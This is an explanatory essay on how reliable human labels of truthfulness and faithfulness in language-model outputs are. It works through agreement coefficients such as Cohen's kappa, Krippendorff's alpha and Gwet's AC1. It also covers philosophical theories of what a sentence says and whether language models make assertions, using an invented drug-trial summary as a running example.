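# How reliable human labels of what a model's output claims are, and how rater instructions change them

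## What raters decide when they label an output

Asking human raters is a standard way to find out how much of a language model's output (the text it produces) is true. A rater, whom many papers call an annotator, reads an output and records a label such as "true", "supported" or "unsupported". Labels of truth measure truthfulness, which is whether the output's claims hold in the world, while labels of support measure faithfulness, which is whether a given source backs them up. An output can pass on one measure and fail on the other, since a summary can faithfully repeat an article's mistake or add a true fact that the article never mentions.

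Researchers sometimes use the labels to score a system directly. In *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (2026), ten students rated on a scale of 1 to 5 how well the source document supported turns of machine-written podcasts. Labels also go into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of marked examples used to compare later systems. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) built one from summary sentences, each labelled by two raters. Human labels are also used to check models that do the labelling. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two raters judged samples from each stage of an automated pipeline and resolved their disagreements, and the agreed labels became the gold standard for measuring the model's performance. Researchers check automated judges, language models that label outputs in place of people, in the same way. Errors in the human labels can therefore distort system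 scores, benchmarks and the checks on automated labelling.

### Two judgements in one label

To label an output, a rater first decides what it claims, meaning which proposition it puts forward as true, and then judges that claim. The first step is easy to miss with a sentence like "Paris is the capital of France". It becomes noticeable when a sentence has several readings, that is, several propositions that a reasonable person could take it to express in its context.

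Suppose a model summarises a trial report with the output "Some patients improved after taking the drug." According to the report, all 40 patients who took the drug improved, and so did all 40 who took a placebo. Whether the report supports the output depends on how the rater reads the output.

| Reading of the output | Verdict against the source |
|---|---|
| At least one patient improved, after taking the drug | Supported |
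| Some patients improved, but not all of them | Contradicted |
| Some patients improved because of the drug | Unsupported |

A careful rater could choose any of these rows. If "some" means at least one and "after" gives only the order of events, the sentence is correct. But a writer who knew that all forty of forty patients had recovered would normally write "all", so another rater will take the sentence to mean that not everyone recovered. When people talk about medicine, "after taking the drug" also sounds like an explanation of the recovery. Theories of meaning differ on which of these propositions the sentence states and which it only suggests.

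The table marks the causal reading "unsupported" because equal results in both groups give no reason to credit the drug, but don't prove that it helped nobody. A strict rater might still choose "contradicted". Raters who differ in this way agree on what the sentence claims but disagree about the evidence, and that calls for a different remedy from a disagreement about the word "some".

A two-way label hides most of these differences in reading. If the only options are "supported" and "unsupported", the rater who reads "some but not all" and the rater who reads "because of the drug" both choose "unsupported", even though they disagree about what the output claims. If instead a well-run trial had found improvement in 30 of 40 patients on the drug and 10 of 40 on the placebo, all three readings would be supported, and the labels would show no difference between the raters. Labels reveal differences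 in reading only when the facts support one reading and not another, so a high rate of matching labels is weak evidence that raters understood the outputs in the same way.

Evaluations often record only the verdict. The prompt for an automated judge in *Averaging Bias* (2026) supplies a document and one summary sentence and permits a reply of 0 or 1. Human raters for *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) likewise gave a single yes or no under the heading "Factual?". Their guidelines settled in advance how to read one kind of claim. If the source reports that a man named Adam Smith fainted after a COVID-19 vaccination, the sentence "People fainted after COVID-19 vaccination" counts as an invalid generalisation. The researchers decided what the plural means when they wrote the guideline, but the 0 or 1 in the data does not record that decision. A longer scale does not help much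 either. On the podcast study's scale, a 3 means that a turn has some connection to the source but includes unsupported claims, yet a rater torn between two readings of one claim could also choose 3.

Some designs record more than a final label. The judge prompt in *WinSyn* (2026) requires the model to write out each claim, then its verdict, the passage that supports it and a short reason, so a person can inspect both how the model read the claim and how it judged the support. This works only if the model restates the claim in its own words. If it copies "Some patients improved after taking the drug" into the claim field, all three readings remain open. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) splits Wikipedia sentences into smaller claims and gives raters a checkbox, separate from the support score, for claims that misstate the original sentence. The raters for *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*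 recorded intermediate decisions along with the final label, including whether the sentence was ambiguous.

An older framework separates the two judgements further. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) had five raters judge each output in two stages. The raters first saw the output and any preceding conversation, but no source. For summaries, they were asked, "Is all of the information relayed by the system summary interpretable to you?" Only raters who answered yes went on to see the source and decide whether it supported everything in the output. As a test, they considered whether one could accurately put "according to the news article" in front of the sentence. Rashkin and colleagues hid the source at first because readers forgive unclear writing, especially when they can fill the gaps from a document in front of them.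 Similarly, a rater of the trial report who already knows that everyone improved may come to favour whichever reading fits.

For the drug sentence, though, all five raters would presumably agree that it is interpretable, then carry up to three different readings into the second stage, where they give only a verdict and not the reading behind it. The instructions for that stage also conflict. Raters should apply the "according to" test strictly, without assumptions beyond what the text conveys, which favours reading "some" as "at least one". But they should also reject outputs that are misleadingly worded or leave out important context, and a sentence that says "some" for "all" and omits the placebo group arguably does both. Rashkin and colleagues allow for part of this. Their formal definition relies on a "generic hearer", and they accept that real raters will depart from that ideal according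 to their background and expertise.

### Reliability and validity

Labels are reliable to the extent that they stay the same when something incidental changes, such as the person doing the rating. They are valid if they measure what the evaluation is supposed to measure. Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008) notes that labels must be reliable to be valid, but that reliability doesn't ensure validity, since two witnesses may share a prejudice and both be wrong. If every rater takes "some" to mean "at least one", they will all label the drug sentence "supported". Those labels would be perfectly reliable but useless to a hospital that wanted to find summaries likely to mislead its patients.

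An output's label can change when a different person applies the same instruction, when the same person labels the output again a month later, or when the instruction changes. The instruction is everything that tells raters how to judge: the question, the definitions, the examples, the answer options and the order of the steps. Published agreement figures mostly measure whether different people give the same labels. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, call this reproducibility and argue that it is the strongest kind of reliability that researchers can feasibly test. Their definition requires raters to share the same instructions, so an agreement figure of this kind holds only for the instruction the raters used.

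The drug sentence illustrates this limitation. Raters told to mark it "supported" if at least one patient fits the description should all do so, while raters told to judge what an ordinary patient would believe after reading it may all choose "unsupported". Each group would then agree perfectly, but their labels would contradict the other group's. Only a test that compares different wordings of the instructions could reveal this.

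Survey statisticians have long modelled an answer as a true value plus error, and *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to labelling. It divides the error in a label into parts due to the item (some items are hard or ambiguous for everyone), the rater (expertise, strictness) and the moment (fatigue, distraction). It illustrates the item's part with the claim "A recent study proves that coffee cures depression", which one rater labels "unverifiable" both times and another labels "false" both times. The raters can differ because the claim can be read as being about a study or about coffee. In a second version of the model, each rater may have a personal "true" label for an item, so a steady difference in interpretation no longer counts as error.

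Chew and colleagues measured rater error in two ways on 500 items from a natural language inference dataset, a task in which raters decide whether one sentence follows from another. Four raters labelled every item and explained their choices, and two months later the same four judged the pooled labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. The odds of an error, measured against the consensus label, were about nine times higher on ambiguous items than on the rest. When each rater's own later judgement was the standard instead, the odds on ambiguous items were only about two thirds of those on the rest. Raters disagreed with one another over the ambiguous items but stood by their own labels, which looks more like settled difference than carelessness. I would not rely on the factor of nine, because the team identified ambiguous items partly from the pattern of the labels and had only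 four raters.

 Their model also leaves out the instructions, which they list among the factors for future work.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. If two raters label 100 outputs for support, percent agreement is the number of outputs they label the same way.

| | B: supported | B: unsupported | Total |
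|---|---|---|---|
| A: supported | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| A: unsupported | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The raters agree on 80 + 5 outputs, or 85%. This figure can overstate their reliability, because two people who choose "supported" most of the time will often match without reading anything. In an extreme case from Artstein and Poesio, 95% of items fall under one label, and two raters who guess at that rate agree on 90.5% of items.

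Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, Pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. To find Pₑ, suppose each rater keeps the same overall rates but assigns labels at random. Both would say "supported" on 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5% of outputs and "unsupported" on 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5%, for a total of 78%. The raters agreed on 85%, which is 7 percentage points above chance out of a possible 22, so κ = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.07 / 0.22, or about 0.32.

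The same 85% agreement can give a much higher kappa. If both raters had said "supported" on 45 outputs and "unsupported" on 40, with the same splits of 5 and 10, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa 0.70. Kappa is lower in the original table because one label dominates. Many researchers call this a paradox and treat the low value as an artefact. Artstein and Poesio defend the low value, and their argument is persuasive for faithfulness labels. Reliability means being able to tell the categories apart, and when one category is very common, the test is whether raters agree on the rare one. In the original table, at least one rater said "unsupported" on 20 outputs and both did on only 5, which is a good reason for concern when the evaluation is meant to catch unsupported claims.

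Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead, as α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, with missing labels and with ordered scales. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a shorter formula for two raters and two possible labels, which pools both raters' labels. The table holds 200 labels, 175 "supported" and 25 "unsupported", and the raters disagree on 15 items, so α = 1 − (199 × 15) / (175 × 25), again about 0.32.

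Alpha nearly matches kappa here partly by luck. Hayes and Krippendorff, and also Artstein and Poesio, tie alpha to a different coefficient, Scott's pi, although James (2026), in the guide *Counting on Consensus*, describes alpha and kappa as mathematically equivalent for two raters and unordered labels. The arithmetic supports the link to Scott's pi. If rater A is the stricter one in all 15 mismatches, alpha stays at 0.32 while kappa rises to 0.35, because kappa estimates chance agreement from each rater's own label frequencies. The gap is small, but it matters in principle because a rater who always reads "some" as "not all" will produce this kind of one-sided disagreement, and a measure of reliability should count it in full.

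Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. The general formula, which appears in *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, reduces for two labels to Pₑ = 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of one label. With π = 0.875, chance agreement is about 22% and AC1 is 0.81. As one label comes to dominate, kappa's chance term rises towards 1 and AC1's falls towards 0, so the two coefficients diverge on data as imbalanced as faithfulness labels tend to be. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) uses AC1 as its main measure of agreement between people and models because kappa drops sharply when relevant documents are scarce.

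AC1's stability also means that it can stay high when one rater gives every output the same label. If rater B had simply clicked "supported" 100 times while rater A's labels stayed the same, percent agreement would still be 85%. Kappa would be exactly 0, as it was in some subsets of the data in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, where one rater never varied. AC1 would rise to 0.83, slightly higher than when rater B actually judged the outputs. A high AC1 on lopsided data therefore shows that raters seldom differ, but not that they can recognise an unsupported claim.

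The usual verbal grades also don't carry over from one coefficient to another. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports a pair of clinicians whose diagnostic agreement was "moderate" by kappa (0.565) but "substantial" by AC1 (0.757) on the same scale. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* notes that the scale was made for kappa and does not suit AC1. James also recommends reporting confidence intervals, which can be wide. In the table of 100 outputs, the 95% interval around the kappa of 0.32 runs from about 0.06 to 0.58 by the standard large-sample formula. Printing the four counts alongside any coefficient takes one line and lets readers see how few "unsupported" labels the figure depends on.

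## Deciding what counts as said

Even perfectly reliable labels don't settle which reading of an output raters should judge. Philosophers and linguists have argued since the 1960s about a general form of this question, namely which part of an utterance's meaning determines whether it is true (what is said) and which part the speaker merely suggests. *Relevance Theory and the Saying/Implicating Distinction* (2004) reports that some such distinction is widely accepted, but that there is much less agreement about how to draw it. The choice can change a label, as in the drug trial where everyone improved with or without the drug. There, "Some patients improved after taking the drug" is supported under some theories and unsupported under others.

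### Grice on saying and implicating

The usual starting point is an invented conversation in Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Someone asks how a man is getting on in his job at a bank, and a friend answers that the man likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The friend may be hinting that the man is easily tempted, but all the friend has said about prison is that the man hasn't been there. Grice calls such a hint an implicature. What a speaker says, in Grice's sense, is close to the conventional meaning of the words. To know what was said, a hearer who knows the language still has to work out whom the speaker means, when the speaker is talking, and which sense of an ambiguous phrase applies. For example, a man "in the grip of a vice" may have a bad habit or a trapped hand.

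Implicatures arise because hearers assume that speakers cooperate. For Grice, this means giving as much information as the exchange needs, saying only what they believe and have evidence for, staying relevant and being clear. A reader of the drug sentence would notice that the writer chose "some", although "all" is just as short and more informative. Nothing suggests that the writer is being unhelpful, so the writer presumably either lacked evidence for "all" or believed it was false. Since the writer had the whole report, the reader would conclude that some patients did not improve.

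That last step depends on what the reader believes about the writer. *Saying, meaning, and implicating* discusses an 1867 passage in which John Stuart Mill observed that a hearer can infer "not all" only by assuming that the speaker knew whether it was all. A rater who suspects that the model processed only half the report should stop a step earlier and conclude only that the writer did not know whether "all" was true. Mill also thought that anyone who takes "some" to mean "some but not all" mistakes a feature of conversation for logic (Bianchi, 2013, *Implicating*).

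On this account, the drug sentence says that at least one patient improved after taking the drug. The trial report supports that. "Not all of them" and "because of the drug" are implicatures, and an implicature can be false even when what the writer said is true. A matching instruction for raters would be: "Judge only what the words mean here. Ignore anything the writer could take back without contradicting the sentence."

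The second half of that instruction is Grice's cancellation test. A writer can add "in fact, all of them did" or "though the drug had nothing to do with it" without contradiction, so neither suggestion counts, whereas adding "but nobody improved" would be a contradiction. A rater can run this test in a few seconds, and Bottyan argues that it is the only practical one among Grice's six marks of implicature, although passing it does not prove that something is an implicature. In the vice example, a speaker can add "I mean the tool, not a bad habit" without contradiction, but if he had meant the habit, it would have been part of what he said. The test therefore shows which meanings the words leave open, but not whether such a meaning is an implicature or one sense of an ambiguous word.

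A rater who followed Grice's own line to the letter would also pass some unsupported causal claims, which few evaluators would want. Grice considers a speaker who says that a man is an Englishman and is, therefore, brave. The speaker has committed himself to the view that bravery follows from being English, but Grice would not call the utterance strictly false if it doesn't follow. He treats the "therefore" as a conventional implicature, one carried by the meaning of a word. By the same reasoning, "The patients took the drug and therefore improved" would be strictly true of the trial, since they took it and improved. An instruction based on the cancellation test, which ignores only what a writer could take back, would catch the error, because nobody can write "therefore improved, though not because of the drug" without contradiction.

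### Explicature and impliciture

On the strictest reading, "I have had breakfast" is true if the speaker ate breakfast once, twenty years ago. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, who developed relevance theory in the 1980s, thought it absurd to treat that reading as what the speaker said. They replaced Grice's category of "what is said" with the explicature, the full proposition that a speaker explicitly communicates. In their definition, an explicature develops the sentence's logical form, the incomplete structure that grammar and vocabulary supply before context adds anything. Recanati (1989), in *The Pragmatics of What is Said*, lists three processes hearers use to work out this proposition: choosing among the senses of ambiguous words, fixing references, and enriching the result with material from the context, such as "this morning" in the breakfast example.

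Robyn Carston applied the idea to "and". "They got married and had many children" suggests that the marriage came first, a suggestion that disappears when the two halves are swapped. Grice treats this order as an implicature, while Carston includes it in what the speaker explicitly communicates. In Recanati's summary of her analysis, the hearer infers the order when working out which times the past tenses refer to, and takes the couple to have married at some time *t* and had children at a later time *t* + *n*. According to a *Review Article* on her later book *Thoughts and Utterances* (2002), Carston drops "what is said" as a theoretical term there and works only with explicature and implicature.

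A relevance theorist would probably fill in much of the drug sentence from context. "Patients" becomes the patients in this trial's drug group, and "improved" becomes improved on whatever the trial measured. Someone reading a summary of a drug trial wants to know whether the drug works, so "after" is likely to become "after, and as a result of". That causal explicature makes the sentence unsupported. Whether "some" also becomes "some but not all" depends on how much the difference matters to that reader. The instruction to raters would be: "Write out in full what the writer is openly telling the reader, adding whatever the context supplies, and judge that."

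Raters may fill in different things, and the theory is of only limited help to them. *Exploding Explicatures* argues that defenders of explicature define it in three ways that can pick out different things, so a guideline that used the word without defining it would leave raters to choose among the definitions. Relevance theorists also disagree about how much the words themselves fix. *Speech act pluralism minimal content and pragmemes* (2010) contrasts moderate contextualists such as Carston, who think that words generally have conventional meanings apart from any context, with radical ones such as Sperber and Wilson, who think that even words get their complete meaning only in use. On the radical view, a rater can't rely on a settled meaning of "improved" and needs the trial's own definition.

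Bach (1994), in *Conversational Impliciture*, accepts that hearers fill things in but objects to calling the result explicit, because the added material is not in the sentence. He calls it impliciture, a category between saying and implicating, and it can arise in two ways. Some sentences do not express a complete proposition even after the hearer has worked out what the words refer to. "Steel isn't strong enough" cannot be true or false until the hearer knows what the steel has to be strong enough for, and Bach calls filling this in "completion". Other sentences do express a complete proposition, but the speaker means a more elaborate one. When a mother tells a son who is upset over a cut finger, "You're not going to die", she means that he won't die from the cut, and Bach calls this "expansion".

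Raters can apply the distinction between impliciture and implicature. An impliciture is built out of the sentence, and the speaker could have spelled it out by inserting a few words. An implicature is a separate proposition, as when someone says "It's after 10" to suggest that a restaurant has closed. Insertion works for two of the readings of the drug sentence: "Some {but not all} patients improved after {and because of} taking the drug." No such insertion produces "Doctors should prescribe it", so that would be an implicature. In *Impliciture vs. explicature*, Bach finds little difference between his notion and the relevance theorists', since both go beyond what a speaker strictly says and stop short of implicature. For labelling, though, his version has the advantage of keeping the strict content separate. Instructions can then include two questions: "Is the sentence supported as worded?"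 (for the drug sentence, yes) and "Is it supported as the writer would normally mean it?" (for the drug sentence, no).

Bach also notices that asking raters to restate a claim can cause a problem, because a more explicit wording can suggest something the original did not. Someone who says "John has three cars", meaning at least three, does not suggest that three is the wrong number, but if she says "John has at least three cars", she may well suggest that he has more. Similarly, a rater who rewrites the drug sentence as "At least one patient improved" makes the strict reading explicit but also hints that perhaps only one or two did.

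### Whether ordinary readers decide

Both Grice and the relevance theorists use a theory of communication to decide what counts as said. Recanati thinks the decision must fit what ordinary speakers already take people to be saying. He considers the Minimalist Principle, by which context adds to what is said only when the sentence needs the addition to express a complete proposition. Applying that principle requires knowing which gaps the sentence has, and he points out that theorists find the gaps by starting from an intuition about what someone said. He therefore proposes the Availability Principle, which Bach quotes as the advice that "we should always try to preserve our pre-theoretic intuitions".

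Applied to labelling, this principle would make raters' untrained judgements the evidence. A guideline that overrode them would risk replacing what the evaluation was meant to measure. The principle doesn't determine in advance how to read the drug sentence. Someone has to find out how ordinary readers take it, as experimenters have done for "some" and similar words. The instruction to raters would avoid theory: "What does this sentence tell you? Judge that."

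Bach doubts that intuitions are steady enough to settle what a speaker said. On Recanati's view, "I haven't eaten dinner today" can report what a speaker of "I haven't eaten" said, but Bach says many people who compare the two sentences will deny that they say the same thing. And when people hear "Jack and Jill are married", they understand that the two are married to each other but tend not to count this as part of what the speaker said. Bach suspects that ordinary intuitions blur the difference between saying something and getting it across. A defender of availability could answer that comparing two sentences makes people analyse wording, which they don't do when they understand a remark. That reply is reasonable, but it implies that the answer depends on how one asks, so an evaluation that relies on intuitions would have to report the question along with the labels.

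Recanati's treatment of omitted domains is useful even to those who reject his principle. "One boy came", said of a class, looks like a case of enrichment, because "One boy in the class came" entails the shorter sentence. But "Every boy in the class came" does not entail that every boy in the world did, so a hearer who takes "Every boy came" to be about the class cannot have reached that reading simply by adding information. Recanati prefers to say that "every" always leaves a gap for the group in question, which the context must fill before the sentence says anything complete. If so, a rater who reads "Every patient improved" as being about this trial has added nothing, and even a strict instruction should allow it. Bach sees no such gap, so for him the restriction to this trial is part of what the writer leaves implicit.

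### Minimal content, and many contents at once

Emma Borg, in *Minimal Semantics* (2004), and Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore, in *Insensitive Semantics* (2005), defend a strict level of meaning against the enrichers. Context may determine what "she" or "yesterday" refers to and which sense of an ambiguous word applies, but it adds very little else. The resulting minimal proposition is what the sentence itself means, even if nobody would use it to communicate only that. Borg distinguishes this content from what the speaker asserts. The minimal content of the drug sentence is that at least one patient improved after taking the drug, so the label is "supported". The instruction to raters is, "Settle who and what the words refer to, then judge the words and add nothing."

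Such an instruction leaves raters little room to differ, but it works poorly for sentences that leave part of their meaning unstated. Bach considers the minimalist proposal that "Tipper is ready" means that Tipper is ready for something or other, and objects that nobody could use the sentence to say that. If an output contains "The dose was too low", the minimal reading would be that the dose was too low for something or other, which is true of almost any dose. Raters would agree on "supported" without checking anything a doctor would want to know.

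Cappelen and Lepore combine minimalism with speech act pluralism, the view that a single utterance says indefinitely many things, including the minimal proposition, and that what counts as said depends partly on the situation of the person reporting it. A doctor might tell a colleague that the summary says the drug worked, while a statistician might insist that it says only that someone got better. On this view, both reports could be true.

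If pluralism is right, the question "Is what the summary says supported?" wrongly assumes that the summary says only one thing. Evaluators would instead name the proposition, as in "Does the report support the claim that the drug made patients improve?" Whoever designs the evaluation would then choose which propositions to ask about. A hospital worried about misleading summaries, for example, would ask about the causal claim.

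### When no single proposition fits

Grice expected some indeterminacy, but only in implicatures. He says that if several explanations would make sense of a remark and the list of them is open, what the speaker implicates is indeterminate too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts lack of determinacy among the problems for theories like his. Ray Buchanan argued in 2010 that the problem also affects what speakers directly mean. Hodgson (2018) sets out Buchanan's argument in order to answer it in *Meaning underdetermines what is said, therefore utterances express many propositions*.

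Buchanan argues that what a speaker means need not be a proposition. In Buchanan's example, Tim asks Chet an hour before a party whether they are ready, and Chet's reply includes "Every beer is in the bucket." Chet can't mean every beer in existence, but he might mean that every beer they bought at the bodega is in the bucket in the backyard, or that every beer at the apartment is in the bucket next to the hot tub, among several other candidates. Tim understands Chet perfectly well if he thinks of any of them. On the standard view of communication, a speaker means one particular proposition, and the hearer must grasp that proposition to understand the speaker. Since Tim didn't have to grasp any particular candidate, the standard view must be wrong somewhere.

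Hodgson accepts the case but draws a milder conclusion. Chet means all the candidates, and Tim understands him by grasping at least one. On this view, people still communicate propositions, but they say many at once with most ordinary utterances. Hodgson also concedes that for some propositions, it may be unclear whether Chet said them. The problem also arises with words other than "every" and "the". One of Carston's examples is "This steak is raw", said of a steak that has been cooked but not for long enough, where "raw" can express a range of slightly different concepts.

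A minimalist could also reply that the sentence does encode one proposition. Hodgson points out that this proposition would have to be that every beer in existence is in the only bucket in existence. That is obviously false, and a hearer who grasped only that would not have understood Chet.

Chet doesn't care which candidate Tim picks, because the differences between them don't matter for the party. Much of the indeterminacy in outputs will be equally harmless, since a rater will reach the same verdict whichever candidate they choose. It matters when the facts support some candidates but not others. Suppose researchers assigned 45 patients to the drug. Five dropped out before the first dose and nobody recorded their outcomes, while the other 40 took the drug and improved. "Every patient in the drug group improved" is supported if it concerns the 40 who took the drug and unsupported if it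 concerns all 45. Two careful raters could disagree about this claim without either making a mistake.

The drug sentence is less clearly a case of this kind. Buchanan's argument depends on a speaker who would be content with any of the candidates, but a human writer would almost certainly prefer one of "the drug worked" and "somebody got better at some point", and could say which she meant. Raters cannot resolve the question that way when the writer is a language model, and it is disputed whether a model has any communicative intention for them to recover. In practice they have to ask what a reader would take a writer of that sentence to mean, as Rashkin and colleagues did with their "generic hearer".

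Kai von Fintel and Anthony Gillies reach a related view in *Might Made Right* (2011), using sentences such as "The keys might be in the drawer." Whether that sentence is true depends on whose information counts, the speaker's alone or that of everyone in the room, and often nothing determines which. They propose that the context is a "cloud" of contexts, each of which gives the sentence a different proposition. The speaker needs to be in a position to assert only one of these propositions, but the hearer responds to the strongest one that she can reasonably have an opinion about. So someone who has just searched the drawer can answer "No, they can't be", even though the speaker did nothing wrong.

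Their account concerns "might" and similar words, and extending it to "some" or "after" would take further argument. Where it applies, it gives an evaluator a choice of standard. If an output states that a drug might be harmful, a rater who judges from the speaker's position can accept it because the report leaves the possibility open, while one who judges from the hearer's position and knows of later trials can reject it. Faithfulness labels partly avoid this problem by naming a source, which fixes whose information counts. Truthfulness labels still have it unless raters are told what evidence they may use.

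### Where the theories give different labels

The theories disagree about the boundary, but they may not often produce different labels. A label changes only if one theory adds something to the words that another leaves out, and the difference matters given the facts. The table applies this to nine sentences about an invented version of the drug trial. The "Words alone" column follows the minimalists. The "Context filled in" column follows the relevance theorists, and also Bach if raters judge the impliciture. References such as "the trial" are settled in both columns.

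| Output sentence | What the report states | Words alone | Context filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial lasted twelve weeks. | Twelve weeks | Supported | Supported |
| Half of the patients took a placebo. | 40 of 80 | Supported | Supported |
| The drug came as a tablet. | Injection only | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| The drug caused kidney damage. | Nothing about kidneys | Unsupported | Unsupported |
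| Some patients improved after taking the drug. | All 80 improved, on drug or placebo | Supported | Unsupported or contradicted |
| Four patients had a rash. | Five had a rash | Supported | Contradicted |
| Two patients stopped the drug and had headaches. | The headaches came first | Supported | Contradicted |
| Everyone improved. | All 80 trial patients improved | Unsupported | Supported |
| Pain scores fell by 20 points. | They fell by 19.6 | Contradicted | Supported |

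The theories give the same result for the first four sentences, and much factual prose is like them. Their results differ for the others, over quantifiers and cause, number, order, omitted domain and rounding. For the rash sentence, the "words alone" column follows the tradition in which "four" means at least four. Bach holds that such a sentence normally conveys an exact count, but that this isn't its strictly literal meaning. Some linguists hold that number words are exact in their literal meaning, which would remove that difference. For "Everyone improved", Recanati could agree with the right-hand column and still keep his account of gaps, since the context has to supply the group before there is anything to judge.

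The last two rows also show that a strict instruction is not necessarily cautious. Raters who judge the words alone will excuse the output on "some", "four" and "and", but penalise it for "everyone" and for rounding 19.6 to 20. An evaluator who wants raters to allow for obvious domains and sensible rounding, but not to supply causes, has to say so case by case, because none of the theories makes exactly that distinction.

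The invented sentences cannot show how common such cases are in real evaluations. A research team could estimate this for its own data by having raters label a sample under both instructions and counting the labels that change. Even a small share of changed labels can matter. Suppose 1,000 sentences contain 50 that are unsupported under either instruction and 30 more that are unsupported only when raters fill in the context. The labels match for 97% of the sentences, but the measured rate of unsupported sentences is 5% under one instruction and 8% under the other. If an evaluation uses one instruction for last year's model and the other for this year's, the new model could appear much worse even if it is no worse.

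### What a split between raters means

Suppose one rater labels the drug sentence "supported" and another labels it "unsupported". If they were instructed to judge only the words, Grice and the minimalists would count the second label as an error, because that rater judged a suggestion as if the writer had stated it. A few worked examples might correct this. If they were instead instructed to judge the full message, and the first rater judged only the words, relevance theorists would count the first label as the error.

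Many instructions ask only whether the source supports what the summary says. Two raters may then answer different questions, both correctly. *Explicature, what is said and Gricean factorization criteria* argues that Grice's notion of what is said and the relevance theorists' notion of explicature have different motivations, and that the philosophical idea of saying is compatible with the psychological account of how people understand one another. If so, one rater has reported what the words strictly say and the other the message that gets across. More training would not help until someone decided which of these the evaluation needed.

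On Recanati's view, if both raters are competent readers who know the context, their disagreement shows that readers understand the sentence differently. If four in ten such readers take the sentence causally, a summary that uses it will leave four in ten with an unsupported belief, so the proportion is worth reporting. Pluralists would go further and call both labels correct, since each describes a different thing the output says. Hodgson's view also makes both labels correct when both readings belong to the set that a speaker would have meant.

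An evaluator can narrow down these explanations by spelling out both readings and asking each rater for a verdict on each. If the raters agree on both verdicts, they agree about the trial, and their original labels differed because they chose different readings. The evaluator can then show them the instruction again and ask which reading it calls for. A rater who changes her mind had probably misread it. If both raters understand the alternative and keep to their own choice, either the instruction does not determine which reading to use or the sentence has no single correct reading. A majority vote on the original labels would hide the reason for the disagreement, since a two-to-one split produces the same final "unsupported" whichever explanation is right.

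## Deciding whether the output asserted it, and how strongly

Raters who agree on what a sentence means can still disagree about whether an output presents it as true. "The drug caused kidney damage" might be a finding in a summary of a clinical trial report, a character's line in a story the user asked for, or a quotation from a lawsuit. If the trial report never mentions kidneys, a rater should mark the sentence "unsupported" only in the summary, because the output doesn't present the damage as fact in the other two cases. Philosophers use the term "assertion" for presenting something as fact, and they disagree about what it requires of a speaker.

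### Intention, commitment and norms

On Grice's 1957 account, a speaker asserts something only if they intend the hearer to believe it, intend the hearer to recognise that intention, and intend this recognition to be part of the hearer's reason for believing it. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, show the appeal of such accounts with ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell out "N'djamena is the capital of Chad". The sentence is true, but nobody has asserted it. If a language model has no intentions towards its readers, on this account it hasn't asserted anything either, however accurate its output.

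Another tradition, going back to Charles Sanders Peirce, defines assertion as a commitment. A speaker who asserts something takes responsibility for its truth and accepts the social consequences if it turns out to be false. Others can expect the speaker to defend the statement, give reasons for it, avoid contradicting it a moment later and withdraw it if the evidence goes against it. Williams and Bayne think that advanced chatbots meet these expectations impressively well, though imperfectly. It is less clear that a chatbot faces such consequences when it is wrong.

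Other philosophers define assertion by a rule, but disagree about whether the rule is to say only what one knows, what one believes, what one has good evidence for or what is true. A speaker who breaks the rule has still made an assertion, provided the rule applies to her. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn argue that it applies only to speakers whose outputs have the function of describing things and whom others can sanction. As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, sanctions require that people keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough users press a complaint button. It meets the first two conditions, yet its readings don't seem to be assertions. Butlin and Viebahn think that some chatbots may also meet those two,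 but that current ones fail the third because they have no interests that could be harmed.

### Whether language models assert

The strongest reason to think that models assert things is that they produce different kinds of output. A chatbot can tell a story, ask a question, quote someone or answer a factual query. Researchers who worry about "hallucinations" care about falsehoods in the answer but not in the story, which makes sense only if some outputs present things as facts and others don't. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) quotes a related argument that if an airport employee asserts something by announcing a gate change over a loudspeaker, the same announcement made by a computer should be an assertion too. A philosopher who thinks assertion requires intentions could call the computer's version "quasi-assertion", but passengers might learn about the gate change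 from it in the same way.

Sceptics reply that models lack understanding, beliefs and intentions, a grasp of other minds, or any stake in being right. Tiehen argues in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* that models cannot learn or understand causal relations, and so can't have the grasp of other minds that speech acts require.

Objections about what models can do depend on evidence that keeps changing. Williams and Bayne cite an experiment in which researchers found patterns of activity inside two Llama models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting that activity made the models treat false statements as true, which suggests something at least partly like belief. Williams and Bayne also call models' reasoning about other minds brittle at best, but they were judging the systems of 2024.

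The objection from interests is stronger, since a more capable model does not necessarily have more to lose. Its weak point is the link between sanctions and assertion. A stranger who gives a tourist wrong directions and never sees him again loses nothing, but she has surely asserted something. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that she is still the kind of being for whom losing credibility is bad.

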